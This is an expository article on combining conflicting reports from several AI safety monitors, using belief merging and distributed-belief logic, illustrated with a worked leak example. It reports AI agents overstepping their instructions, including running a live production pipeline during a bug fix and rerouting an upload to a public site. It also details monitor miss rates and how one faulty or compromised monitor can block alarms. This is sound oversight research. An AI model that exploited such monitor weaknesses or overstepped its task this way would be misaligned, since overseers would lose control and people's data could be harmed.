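# Pooling conflicting alarms from several AI monitors with belief merging and distributed belief

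## AI monitors, their alarms, and how logic represents them

AI monitoring means checking an AI system's inputs, reasoning or actions while the system is in use or soon afterwards. It matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and sending data over a network, often for hours without anyone watching each step. A monitor is the model, classifier, rule-based program or person that does the checking. A monitor raises an alarm when it reports that an action is dangerous or forbidden.

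Companies often run several monitors over the same agent, and their reports can conflict. One report may indicate that a file went to an outside server, another that nobody had approved the transfer, and a third that the session was harmless. Someone then has to combine these reports into a single account of what happened, and the obvious method is to count votes. Logicians have developed two others. Distributed belief is what follows from the reports taken together. Belief merging selects, from the accounts that respect a shared set of rules, the one closest to all the reports.

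### What monitors read and what they return

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, combines several kinds of monitor, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. A rule program first allows actions that use tools on a fixed read-only list, such as file reading and text search, or that match permissions the user has written. Edits inside the project's folder also go ahead. Everything else goes to a language model, which reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and returns "yes" (block) or "no" (allow). Anthropic strips the agent's commentary from this input so that it cannot lead the model to a bad decision. It also strips the results of commands, because a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate detector reads those results and adds a warning for the agent when they look like an attempt to hijack it. After three blocks in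 a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes to a person.

Some monitors examine a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input, and it can detect properties that the output text does not show. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents software for running probes on live models, distinguishes inline probes, which can stop a model mid-answer, from asynchronous probes, which only observe. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that check users' prompts to Google's Gemini models for signs of a cyberattack, and their findings informed the probes Google now uses. A probe takes little extra computation, since the model computes the activations anyway, but it is less reliable on unfamiliar input. Kramár and colleagues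 found that existing designs trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and they had to devise new designs to fix this.

Language-model judges can take in much more at once. For *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), researchers at Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted failures in real coding sessions, 2,904 in all, and had 16 models read each session from start to finish. Each model also received written criteria for one type of failure, such as exposed passwords or unwanted deletions, and returned a severity score from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm).

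People also act as monitors, but they are not good at routine approvals. In a study that Anthropic commissioned for *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved the agent's commands one by one. Partway through, the organisers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the language-model monitor blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. They were not working on their own code and had little at stake, so the study may understate how careful an owner would be. But ordinary users of the product approve 97% of approval requests, which also suggests that people approve out of habit. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

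### Votes, thresholds and two kinds of error

A yes-or-no verdict is a vote, and a score becomes one once someone chooses a threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. Kramár and colleagues call this threshold τ (tau), and the system intervenes if the probe's score exceeds it.

The choice of threshold alone can decide whether a majority vote raises an alarm. In one of Apollo Research's cases, an agent with instructions to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, changing live data in ways that were hard to reverse. The reference severity was 8. Of the seven judges whose scores Apollo describes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a 2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 gave a 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro a 6, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 a 7. If a score of 7 or above counts as an alarm, only three judges raise one and the majority vote lets the action pass. If 5 or above counts,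 six do and the vote flags it. Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but scored the case low because the fix worked and the system was internal. Its score therefore reflects a view about how much the violation mattered, which nobody could tell from the number alone.

A monitor can miss a dangerous action or raise a false alarm on a harmless one. The miss rate (or false-negative rate) is the share of dangerous actions that the monitor fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate (or false-positive rate) is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Lowering one usually raises the other. For example, the language-model monitor in Anthropic's account works in two stages. The quick first stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a set of real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first has flagged. With both stages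 running, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 actions, but a second stage that can only cancel alarms would be expected to reduce false alarms and increase misses.

Silence from a monitor is weak evidence of safety. To reduce false alarms, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, repeatedly adjusted a monitor that detects cheating in its tests of AI models. It then estimated the monitor's miss rate on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, and it treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. When a monitor raises no alarm, it may have classified the action as harmless, or it may have no information about whether the action was harmful. Any pooling method needs some way to represent the difference.

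### Why run more than one

One reason to combine monitors is to save compute. Kramár and colleagues build a cascade from a probe, which takes little compute, and a language model, which takes much more. The system passes prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, treats those above an upper threshold as attacks, and sends only the rest to the language model. Calling the language model on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone, though with wide error bars. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that a cascade also beat both of its monitors on a different task, even when the language model was the weaker of the two. This suggests that the two monitors pick up different information.

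A cascade avoids disagreement by design because exactly one monitor decides each case, so the probe's score has no effect once the language model takes over. Other arrangements combine the outputs of all the monitors. Apollo Research averaged the scores of different judges and found that this beat asking one judge repeatedly. Repetition removes only a judge's random variation, while averaging different judges also cancels part of their biases. Less of the bias cancels when the models come from the same company. The reference scores also came from a group of language models, so the gain is in agreement with that group.

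The other reason for running several monitors is that they have different inputs. Anthropic observes that a monitor of actions can catch a model that conceals its reasoning, while a monitor of reasoning can catch bad intent behind actions that look harmless. Anthropic's review of its own misses supports this. In most of them, the monitor had detected the danger, such as a deletion, but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. What an action did and whether anyone allowed it are separate facts, and the evidence for them may be in separate records. A single score or vote combines these facts, whereas a logical treatment begins by recording them separately.

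### Three monitors and four possible worlds

One small invented case is enough to show most of what can happen. An agent fails to upload a report to its company's internal drive and tries another route. (Anthropic records a real incident that began this way: the agent's other route was a public code-sharing site, and the monitor blocked it.) Three facts are in question:

- e: data left the company
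- a: the transfer was authorised
- h: there was a harmful leak

A rule connects them. There was a harmful leak if and only if data left the company and the transfer was not authorised. In symbols, with ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ↔ for "if and only if", the rule is

μ: h ↔ (e ∧ ¬a).

Logicians call such a rule an integrity constraint, a statement that every pooled result must satisfy. This rule is a simplification, since an authorised transfer can also do harm.

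A possible world is one complete way the facts could be. Three yes-or-no facts allow eight combinations, and μ excludes four of them, such as the one where data left without authorisation but there was no leak. The remaining worlds, written in the order (e, a, h) with 1 for true and 0 for false, are w1 = (1,0,1), w2 = (1,1,0), w3 = (0,0,0) and w4 = (0,1,0).

Monitor A reads the network log and reports e. Monitor B reads the permission table and reports ¬a. Monitor C, a language model that judges the agent's behaviour, reports ¬h. The last three columns of the table show which worlds are consistent with each report.

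| World | What happened | A: e | B: ¬a | C: ¬h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 = (1,0,1) | Data left without authorisation: a harmful leak | open | open | excluded |
| w2 = (1,1,0) | Data left, with authorisation | open | excluded | open |
| w3 = (0,0,0) | No data left, and no transfer was authorised | excluded | open | open |
| w4 = (0,1,0) | A transfer was authorised, but no data left | excluded | excluded | open |

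In the table, a report is the set of worlds in which everything the monitor put forward is true. A's report is {w1, w2}, B's is {w1, w3} and C's is {w2, w3, w4}. This is the usual convention in belief merging. In *Logic Based Merging*, a survey of the field, Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011) call a finite set of statements a belief base and, for most purposes, treat it as the single statement that joins them all with "and". They call the collection of everyone's bases a profile. Identical bases count separately, so a second judge reporting ¬h would add to the profile without adding a new statement.

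The convention has two drawbacks. It treats two reports in different words as the same report if they leave the same worlds open, and it treats a monitor as having reported every logical consequence of its statements, including consequences that no actual program has derived. Philosophers call the second drawback the problem of logical omniscience, and it does little harm with only three facts.

Statements are consistent if at least one possible world makes them all true. Any two of the three reports are consistent, since A and B share w1, A and C share w2, and B and C share w3. All three together are inconsistent because no world appears in all three sets, so a program that compared reports only in pairs would miss the conflict. The conflict also depends on the rule μ, because without it the combination (1,0,0) would be a possible world, and all three reports would be true there.

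Neither A nor B raised an alarm about a leak. A's report alone is compatible with an authorised transfer (w2), and B's alone is compatible with no transfer (w3). Together, the reports leave only w1, where h is true, so they jointly imply the alarm that neither monitor raised. If the company had asked each monitor only for a verdict on h, it would have received a "no" from C and nothing from A or B, and the implied alarm would have been lost before pooling began.

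None of this proves that a leak took place. Each pair of reports is consistent with exactly one world, a different one for each pair, and in that world the third monitor is wrong. C may have missed a real leak (w1), B may have been wrong because the permission table was out of date (w2), or A may have been wrong because the log listed an internal server as an outside one (w3). Consistency alone gives no reason to prefer one of these explanations.

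### Knowledge, belief and two literatures

Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, uses the same worlds. Its modern form grew out of work by Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951 and Jaakko Hintikka in 1962. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) uses the example of Zoe, who can hear a hen clucking in a yard that she cannot see. The yard may also contain a silent dog. Zoe can rule out the worlds without a hen, but she cannot tell whether she is in the world with a hen and a dog or the world with a hen alone. An accessibility relation represents this by linking each world to the worlds that an agent in that situation considers possible. Zoe knows a statement if it is true in every world linked to the actual one, so she knows that there is a hen but not whether there is a dog.

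Knowledge is always true. In terms of the relation, every world has a link to itself, so someone who knows things never rules out the world that is actual. Belief drops this requirement. The usual condition on belief is only that it be consistent, leaving at least one world open, and the actual world may be missing from those that remain. Suppose the actual world is w1. C's report leaves open w2, w3 and w4, so C "believes" ¬h in the technical sense, and the belief is false. (The word implies nothing about the mental life of a monitor. It covers whatever the monitor puts forward.)

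Monitors' reports can contradict one another if they express beliefs, but not if they express knowledge. If A, B and C reported only what they knew, the actual world would belong to all three sets of worlds they leave open, so their reports would be consistent. The reports in the example conflict, so either at least one is a mistaken belief or μ is false. Because AI monitors miss some problems and raise some false alarms, their reports have to be treated as beliefs.

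Both ways of pooling start from such sets of worlds, but they developed in separate literatures. In the 1980s and 1990s, epistemic logicians defined distributed knowledge as what the members of a group would know if they combined their information. In the standard example, repeated in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025), one agent knows that φ implies ψ, another knows φ, and they can derive ψ only by combining what they know. Distributed belief extends this definition to members who may be wrong. Belief merging came out of the theory of belief change, where the older problem was how to revise one body of beliefs when a new statement takes precedence. Konieczny and Pino Pérez describe merging as the case where several sources conflict and none takes precedence, and they connect it with voting theory. *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can*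 (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2024) still lists merging and the combination of accessibility relations as two separate approaches to distributed belief.

At least two papers have tried to combine belief merging with distributed belief. In *Graded Distributed Belief*, Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) compute what a group believes from the pooled belief bases of its members, adding up the strength with which each member holds a statement. Their example is a funding committee whose members agree that a project belongs on the list if and only if its idea is innovative and its team is strong, a rule of the same form as μ. Ann believes the idea is innovative and Bob believes the team is strong, so together they support a listing that neither could support alone. Two other members deny what Ann and Bob assert, which makes the conflict easier to see than the one between A, B and C. An earlier paper by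 Liau, *A Modal Logic Framework for Multi-agent Belief Fusion*, starts from the problem that such conflicts cause. If the pooled beliefs rule out every possible world, then every statement counts as true in all the remaining worlds, because there are none. The pooled result is then useless, since the group believes both that there was a leak and that there was none.

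## Distributed belief: accept every report, or only those that agree

Distributed belief pools several reports in the most direct way, by accepting them all. A world remains possible only if no monitor has ruled it out, and the group believes whatever is true in every remaining world.

### Intersecting the worlds that monitors leave open

Write C_i(w) for the set of worlds that monitor i considers possible when w is the actual world. These are the worlds that i's accessibility relation links to w. A group G pools its information by intersecting its members' relations, which means keeping a link only if every member's relation contains it. C_G(w) is then the set of worlds that all the members consider possible. With D for distributed belief, the definition is

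Dφ is true at w if and only if φ is true in every world in C_G(w).

In the example, the monitors have already reported, so their sets are the same whichever world is actual. The only world in both A's set and B's set is w1, so A and B have distributed belief that h, even though neither raised that alarm.

This is the best argument for distributed belief. The conclusion follows from two different facts and a rule that connects them. No scheme for weighing A's belief about h against B's could have produced it, because neither has a belief about h.

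However, Galimullin and Kuijer point out that this conclusion is hypothetical, because the members need not actually combine their information. A company's monitors can therefore have distributed belief in a leak while nothing in the system has raised an alarm. The belief-base approach that Lorini and Rozplokhas build on distinguishes explicit from implicit distributed belief. A group's explicit distributed belief is the content of its merged bases, here e, ¬a and the shared rule μ. Its implicit distributed belief is everything that follows from that content. Here h is only implicit, so someone has to deduce it before an operator hears of it.

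Distributed belief also has group monotonicity, which means that a group keeps all its conclusions when new members join. A new member can only remove worlds from the intersection, so a statement that was true in every world before is still true in every world that remains. This looks ideal for a safety team because an extra monitor can never cancel an alarm that the others jointly support.

In Liau's logic, the members can even be databases, which "believe" the facts they store and the consequences of those facts. The logic therefore requires each member's beliefs to be consistent but does not require members to have beliefs about their own beliefs. A network log and a permission table fit that description well.

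### Why the method works for knowledge and collapses for belief

Intersection is safe for knowledge because knowledge never rules out the actual world, so the intersection always contains that world. The result can be incomplete, but everything in it is true.

Beliefs have no such guarantee. C's report excludes w1, the only world consistent with both A's and B's reports, so C_G(w) is empty when G is the whole group.

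Every statement then counts as a belief of the group. This includes h, ¬h, and the claim that the agent deleted the payroll database, which no monitor mentioned. A program that blocks an action when the group believes there was a leak, and releases it when the group believes there was none, would have to do both.

Group monotonicity is now a problem for the safety team, because once the intersection is empty, adding more monitors cannot change it. One mislabelled log entry can erase the combined findings of a hundred monitors that agree with one another, and the empty set doesn't show which report caused the problem.

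One remedy is to trust the most recent observation. Hu and colleagues build the group's view only from what its members have observed. Members rely on their own observations but defer to others who have seen a variable more recently, and the group infers unseen variables from this shared record. Because observations in this setting always match the real state at the time, the result is always consistent, and nobody has to rank the agents. This works well when information was once correct but is now out of date. If B read an old copy of the permission table and another monitor has seen the new one, the group would follow the new one. But recency does not help if A's log lists an internal server as an outside one, because A's evidence is then recent but wrong. C's verdict is a judgement about the whole session, so it hardly counts as an observation.

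### What a group knows and what its members can say

Intersection has a second problem, even when no member is wrong. It assumes that the members can pool everything they have ruled out, including distinctions they cannot express. Under the rival definition, full communication, φ is distributed knowledge only if it follows from the statements that the members individually know.

Galimullin and Kuijer construct a small model that shows how far the two can diverge. It has two agents, here called X and Y, six worlds, and one basic fact, p, which is true in s1, s2 and s3 and false in t1, t2 and t3. The actual world is s2. X considers s2 and t2 possible, and Y considers s1, s2 and t1 possible. Only s2 is in both sets, and p is true there, so X and Y have distributed knowledge of p under the intersection definition.

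Now suppose that X and Y may only talk, in a language that can express p, "not", "or", and what each agent knows. In every world of the model, each agent considers at least one p-world and at least one non-p-world possible, so the same statements are true in all three s-worlds, and likewise in all three t-worlds. X can contribute only statements that are true in both s2 and t2, and any such statement is true in all six worlds. X has ruled out s1 but can't tell Y this, because no sentence in the language is true at s2 and false at s1. Y, too, can contribute only statements that are true in all six worlds. Neither can therefore give the other any information, however long they talk, and p remains open.

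A definition must forbid the agents from getting round this by mentioning their distributed knowledge itself, and Galimullin and Kuijer built the model to show why. Suppose "X and Y have distributed knowledge of p" is true at s2 and nowhere else. The sentence then singles out s2, and the agents can use it to describe each of the other worlds too. X can now say "s2 or t2", Y can say "s1, s2 or t1", and together they learn p, which confirms the supposition. Suppose instead that the sentence is false at s2. It then gives the agents no new way to tell worlds apart, so they learn nothing, which confirms this supposition too. The definition would be circular, and nothing would settle which answer is right.

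The two definitions give the same result for monitors A, B and C. Each of the four worlds differs from the others in e, a or h, so every set of worlds has a sentence that describes it exactly, as A's "e" describes {w1, w2}. The definitions differ when a monitor's evidence is more specific than what it can report. Suppose one activation probe responds to a pattern found in sessions of types 1 and 2, a second responds to a pattern found in types 2 and 3, and each outputs only the word "unusual". A program could infer from the two patterns that the session is of type 2, but not from receiving the same word twice.

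### Twelve ways to share information

Between "members share everything" and "members share what they can say" there are further choices. Galimullin and Kuijer define twelve variants of distributed knowledge by varying the answers to four questions:

- Do the members share statements, or pool the worlds directly?
- Does each contribute one statement or a possibly infinite set?
- Do they speak at the same time or in turn?
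- Must every member end up knowing φ, or is one enough?

Many of the choices make no difference, so the twelve variants reduce to five distinct notions. The table lists them from the hardest for a group to achieve to the easiest. A group that has distributed knowledge of φ in the sense of one row also has it in the sense of every row below.

| How members share | Variants covered |
|---|---|
| One statement each, at the same time or in turn, with one learner or all | 4 |
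| Infinite sets of statements, at the same time or in a simple sequence, and all must learn φ | 2 |
| The same, but one learner is enough | 2 |
| Infinite sets, with further turns allowed after infinitely many have passed, with one learner or all | 2 |
| Direct pooling of worlds (intersection), with one learner or all | 2 |

The four variants in the first row coincide because members can make conditional statements. Suppose that B alone would learn h from an exchange in which A reports e and B reports ¬a. B can instead report "the transfer was not authorised, and if data left the company, there was a harmful leak". Everyone who hears both messages then learns h. Conditional statements make turns unnecessary too, because a member whose statement depends on earlier reports can say "if those things are true, then so is this". Galimullin and Kuijer also prove that the four variants are equivalent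 to full communication.

Infinite messages can establish facts that finite ones cannot. Suppose X knows every entry in an endless list of yes-or-no facts, Y knows every entry in another, and both know that r is true if and only if the lists match. They can establish r by reading out their whole lists, but a finite statement from each is not enough, because entries that neither statement mentions could still differ. Whether the messages suffice can also depend on who needs to learn r. Suppose instead that Y knows r is true when the number of mismatches is even, while X does not know whether the number must be even or odd. Y can work out r from X's list, but X cannot work it out from Y's message, because the language has no sentence for "an even number of mismatches" in an endless list, so Y cannot state the rule. If they speak simultaneously, Y also has no later turn in which to announce the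 answer.

Monitors that exchange only text belong in the first row. Their messages are finite, and a monitor can use "and" to join any finite number of statements into one. So their distributed knowledge is the same as what full communication would give them, and in theory one round in which they all report at once is as good as a long discussion.

In practice, one round may not be enough, for two reasons. First, the equivalence assumes that members see every consequence of what they know and can therefore prepare the right hypothetical statement before receiving any messages. A language model that reads a permission table may never add "if data left the company, there was a harmful leak", though it might well draw the conclusion once A's message arrives. Second, many monitors cannot send arbitrary statements. A classifier that returns "block" or "allow", or a judge that returns a number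 from 1 to 10, shares less than even the first row assumes. To get the benefit of distributed knowledge, a company would have to let its monitors report facts such as e and ¬a.

In all twelve variants, distributed knowledge describes the situation before the monitors share anything. Suppose monitor A knows that data left the company, and monitor B knows that it has no information about the network. Together they have distributed knowledge that "data left the company, and monitor B does not know it". But B can never come to know this as a present fact, because once A tells B that data left, the second half is false. Logs of pooled results about what the monitors know should therefore record the time to which those results apply.

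Restricting the members to text does not prevent the collapse. Galimullin and Kuijer state their results for knowledge but note that the results also hold for arbitrary accessibility relations, and so for beliefs that may be false. If A reports e, B reports ¬a and C reports ¬h, these statements and μ are together inconsistent, so every statement follows from them.

### Cautious and bold belief

Even when a group is inconsistent, some of its members may still agree. In *Cautious Distributed Belief* (2022), Lindqvist, Velázquez-Quesada and Ågotnes use this to avoid the collapse. They call a subgroup consistent at w if its members leave at least one world open in common. A consistent subgroup is maximally consistent if adding any other member of the group would leave no such world. One maximally consistent subgroup can be much smaller than another.

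A group has cautious distributed belief that φ, written D∀, if every maximally consistent subgroup has ordinary distributed belief that φ. *Variations on distributed belief* (Lindqvist, Velázquez-Quesada and Ågotnes, 2024) adds a bold version, written D∃, which requires only that at least one maximally consistent subgroup has distributed belief that φ. The signs ∀ and ∃ mean "every" and "some" in logic. Using maximal consistent parts is common in logics for reasoning with defeasible information, which call the two versions "skeptical" and "credulous". Logicians have also applied the idea to pieces of evidence.

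Monitors A, B and C have three maximally consistent subgroups, and each leaves a single world open.

| Subgroup | World left open | What it believes about the leak |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | w1: data left without authorisation | h |
| {A, C} | w2: data left, with authorisation | ¬h |
| {B, C} | w3: no data left, and no transfer was authorised | ¬h |

The group cautiously believes whatever is true in all of w1, w2 and w3, which is e ∨ ¬a (data left the company or the transfer was not authorised, where ∨ means "or"). This excludes only w4, where both A and B would be wrong. It leaves open whether there was a leak, whether e is true and whether a is true. Exactly one monitor is wrong in each of the three remaining worlds, so the cautious result amounts to assuming that the monitors made no more mistakes than are needed to explain the conflict.

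At the other extreme, the group boldly believes h because {A, B} does, and it boldly believes ¬h because {A, C} does. It does not boldly believe h ∧ ¬h, since no subgroup does. Joining two bold beliefs with "and", or using several as premises in a further deduction, is therefore unsafe, because the result may be something that no set of monitors supports.

"Cautious" describes the standard for belief, and acting only on beliefs that meet it can be reckless. A system that blocks a transfer only when the group cautiously believes in a leak would let this one through, which is a miss in w1. Blocking on bold belief would stop the transfer, which is a false alarm in w2 or w3. Bold belief still requires more than the possibility of harm. If A were the only monitor, its report would leave a leak possible, but the group would not boldly believe h, because no report would have ruled out authorisation.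 Every bold alarm is implied by the combined reports of some set of monitors, which the operator can look up.

Both rules make more errors as monitors are added. The group boldly believes anything that a single consistent member believes, so one false alarm is enough to give it a false bold belief. If each of ten monitors raised a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions, and their errors were independent, the group would boldly believe in danger on about 9.6% of those actions. Cautious belief can miss real leaks, because one contrary report is enough to block it. If each of the ten monitors independently reported "no leak" on 10% of real leaks, the group would fail to cautiously believe in about 65% of those leaks.

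Neither rule depends on how many monitors give the same report. If 99 monitors report a leak and one reports that there was none, the maximally consistent subgroups are the 99 and the one, so the group has no cautious belief about the leak. Adding a dozen copies of C would also change nothing, which is an advantage if the copies would all make the same mistakes. But a single monitor that is broken or controlled by an attacker can block any cautious conclusion that conflicts with its report.

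Lindqvist and colleagues illustrate this blocking effect with three agents. X believes p and ¬q. Y believes q and has no view about p. Z believes p and has no view about q. With only X and Y in the group, each forms a subgroup alone, and the group cautiously believes neither p nor q. When Z joins, it combines with Y, and their subgroup believes both. X also believes p, so the group now cautiously believes p. But X still denies q, so the group does not cautiously believe q, even though the subgroup of Y and Z does. New members can therefore add cautious beliefs, but they can also remove them, as C did when it joined A and B and the group lost h.

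In that example, the model treats X and Z as inconsistent even though their beliefs don't contradict each other. The only world X considers possible and the world where Z is right about p but q is false are different worlds, although they make exactly the same statements true. So the gap between what agents have ruled out and what they can say also affects which of them count as agreeing. If these agents could only exchange statements, X and Z would form a subgroup. The group would still believe p and leave q open in this case, but a program that pools text reports should test whether the statements are consistent. Representing each report as the set of all worlds that make it true does this automatically.

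### What cautious and bold belief preserve

Suppose each monitor's beliefs meet the usual conditions: they are consistent, if the monitor believes φ, it believes that it does (positive introspection), and if it does not believe φ, it believes that it does not (negative introspection). Its beliefs may still be false. The table combines results from both papers by Lindqvist and colleagues on which of these properties the group's beliefs also have.

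| Property of the group's belief | Standard | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never believes an outright contradiction | no | yes | yes |
| Never believes both φ and ¬φ | no | yes | no |
| Believes "φ and ψ" whenever it believes φ and believes ψ | yes | yes | no |
| Positive introspection | yes | no | yes |
| Negative introspection | yes | no | no |
| Keeps its beliefs when members join | yes | no | yes |

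If the members' beliefs are always true, the whole group is consistent, so it is the only maximally consistent subgroup. All three notions then coincide, and every "no" in the table becomes a "yes".

Standard distributed belief preserves introspection but not consistency, whereas cautious belief preserves consistency but can lose introspection. Cautious belief becomes contradictory only if every member's own beliefs are contradictory.

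The group can lose introspection because its members may divide differently in different worlds. In one counterexample from *Cautious Distributed Belief*, the group leaves worlds 1 and 2 open at world 1, but leaves worlds 2 and 3 open at world 2. Let φ be true only in worlds 1 and 2. At world 1 the group cautiously believes φ, but it also considers world 2 possible, where it would not believe φ because world 3 would be open. So it believes φ without believing that it does. The fixed reports of A, B and C cannot produce this failure, since they leave the same worlds open whichever world is actual. It could matter for monitors that also report on one another, such as one that reports whether the others have already raised an alarm.

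Bold belief departs further from ordinary belief. A group can boldly believe φ and boldly believe ψ without boldly believing φ ∧ ψ, so no single accessibility relation can represent it. Its semantics needs a collection of sets of open worlds instead of a single set. The collection contains one set for each maximally consistent subgroup and every set that contains one of these. This is less compact, but it keeps the rival accounts separate. A reviewer would probably find three short accounts of what may have happened more useful than the statement e ∨ ¬a.

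The three notions also differ in expressive power, meaning which situations a formal language can distinguish. A language with standard distributed belief can define the other two. For instance, bold belief in φ holds if and only if some consistent subgroup has distributed belief that φ. The subgroup need not be maximal, because any consistent subgroup that contains it also has that belief.

The reverse does not hold. Lindqvist and colleagues compare two situations. In the first, two agents consider the same single world possible. In the second, each agent considers a different world possible, but the two worlds agree on every fact. Every statement about cautious belief has the same truth value in both situations, and so does every statement about bold belief. Standard distributed belief, however, collapses only in the second. A language with either cautious or bold belief alone is therefore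 strictly less expressive than a language with standard distributed belief.

For cautious belief, Lindqvist and colleagues identify exactly what is missing. It is a symbol for "this group is inconsistent". With that symbol added, standard distributed belief becomes definable:

Dφ ↔ (the group is inconsistent ∨ D∀φ).

If the group is inconsistent, it has standard distributed belief in everything. If it is consistent, standard and cautious belief are the same.

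Such a flag is also useful in a monitoring system. An operator who sees only the group's cautious result, e ∨ ¬a, can't tell whether it came from one monitor that reported exactly this or from three monitors that contradict one another. The first case may need no action. In the second, there may be a leak, and someone should find out which report is wrong.

### When nobody knows which monitor is reliable

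So far the case for cautious belief has been that it avoids absurdity, but other rules can do that too. The computer scientist Paolo Liberatore gives a better argument for it. The conclusions to draw from conflicting sources depend on how reliable each source is. If their reliability is unknown, he argues, the pooled result should contain only what holds however reliability is assigned to them. Treating all sources as equally reliable is also an assumption, and not knowing their reliability doesn't justify it.

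To apply this to A, B and C, we rank the monitors from most to least reliable. We accept the most reliable monitor's report, then each later one in the ranking only if it is consistent with those already accepted. There are six possible rankings.

| Ranking, most reliable first | Rejected report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C or B, A, C | C: ¬h | w1: leak |
| A, C, B or C, A, B | B: ¬a | w2: no leak |
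| B, C, A or C, B, A | A: e | w3: no leak |

A statement holds under all six rankings only if it is true in w1, w2 and w3, which gives e ∨ ¬a, the same result as cautious belief. Accepting reports in order of rank always produces a maximally consistent subgroup, because a monitor is left out only if its report conflicts with those accepted before it. Every maximally consistent subgroup also results from some ranking, namely any that puts its members first. Agreement under all rankings is therefore the same condition as agreement among all maximally consistent subgroups.

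Distance-based merging instead treats the reports as rival descriptions and finds the worlds closest to all of them. Its usual measures give each monitor equal weight, which Liberatore questions.

The argument assumes that nothing is known about which monitors are more reliable, but safety teams rarely know so little. They may have measured a monitor's misses and false alarms, or know that a permission table updates only once a day. In the example, even a little of this information helps. If A is known to be the most reliable, two rankings remain, and both include e, which means that data left the company. A reviewer then knows to check first whether anyone had authorised the transfer. If instead C is known to be the least reliable, both remaining rankings lead to w1, and the group can conclude that there was a leak without knowing whether A or B is more reliable.

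## Belief merging: the closest account that satisfies the constraints

Under cautious and bold belief, a monitor's report counts in full or not at all, because both rules sort monitors into subgroups that agree. Belief merging instead compares worlds and keeps those that satisfy a shared constraint μ and come closest to all the reports together, even if some reports fit them only in part. Konieczny and Pino Pérez give all sources equal priority and treat only μ as beyond dispute. A merging operator Δ takes a profile E and a constraint μ and returns one pooled report, Δμ(E).

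"Closest" can mean many things, so Konieczny and Pino Pérez begin with conditions that any reasonable operator should meet, then look for measures of closeness that meet them.

### The nine postulates

In the table, K1 and K2 are single reports, E1 ⊔ E2 is the profile that combines both groups' reports and keeps repeats, and ⊨ means "implies". An operator that satisfies all nine postulates is called an integrity constraint (IC) merging operator.

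| Postulate | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| IC0 | Δμ(E) ⊨ μ | The result has to respect the shared rule. |
| IC1 | If μ is consistent, so is Δμ(E) | A result that leaves no world open is useless. |
| IC2 | If all the reports are consistent together with μ, Δμ(E) is equivalent to their conjunction with μ | Without a conflict, there is no reason to give anything up. |
| IC3 | Equivalent profiles and equivalent constraints give equivalent results | The wording of a report should make no difference. |
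| IC4 | If K1 ⊨ μ and K2 ⊨ μ, then Δμ({K1, K2}) is consistent with K1 if and only if it is consistent with K2 | Siding with one of two monitors would give that monitor priority. |
| IC5 | Δμ(E1) ∧ Δμ(E2) ⊨ Δμ(E1 ⊔ E2) | A world that two groups both choose should survive when they join. |
| IC6 | Δμ(E1 ⊔ E2) ⊨ Δμ(E1) ∧ Δμ(E2), unless the two groups' results have no world in common | If two groups have chosen worlds in common, the joint group has no reason to choose others. |
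| IC7 | Δμ1(E) ∧ μ2 ⊨ Δμ1∧μ2(E) | A tighter constraint should not disqualify a chosen world that still satisfies it. |
| IC8 | If Δμ1(E) ∧ μ2 is consistent, then Δμ1∧μ2(E) ⊨ Δμ1(E) | A tighter constraint should not bring in a world that lost to one still available. |

Under IC2, merging the reports of A and B must give e ∧ ¬a ∧ μ, which leaves only w1. The two monitors therefore still produce the alarm that neither raised alone, which is the best feature of distributed belief. IC1 prevents the collapse by ensuring that at least one world remains when C is added.

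IC3 excludes an older method called combination, which pools the statements from all the reports and finds the largest consistent sets among them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, one source holds p and q and another holds ¬q. If the first source lists p and q as two statements, the largest consistent sets are {p, q} and {p, ¬q}, and both imply p. If it writes the single statement p ∧ q, the sets are {p ∧ q} and {¬q}, and the second does not imply p. With monitors, what the company believes could then depend on how a program formats its output.

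IC5 and IC6 make agreement between monitors count as evidence, even if one monitor merely copies another's mistakes. Suppose that merging A, B and C leaves w1, w2 and w3 open, as it does under the operators described below, and that another network monitor also reports e. Its report alone leaves w1 and w2 open. Both results include w1 and w2, so merging all four reports must leave exactly those worlds, and the group now believes that data left the company. Cautious distributed belief ignores repeated reports, so it would not change, and it therefore fails IC6.

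IC7 and IC8 often let the team add new information without merging again. If an engineer confirms that data did leave, the team can remove w3 from the result and keep w1 and w2, because merging again under μ ∧ e would give the same answer. The team needs a new merge only if it learns something that contradicts the whole result, here that w4 is the actual world.

Konieczny and Pino Pérez show that when there is only one report K, an IC merging operator revises K by μ as the standard theory of belief revision requires.

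### Every IC operator ranks the worlds

The postulates restrict operators without explaining how to build one. A representation theorem fills this gap. An operator satisfies IC0 to IC8 if and only if some suitable assignment gives each profile E a ranking ≤E of the worlds such that

Δμ(E) leaves open exactly the worlds that rank best under ≤E among those that satisfy μ.

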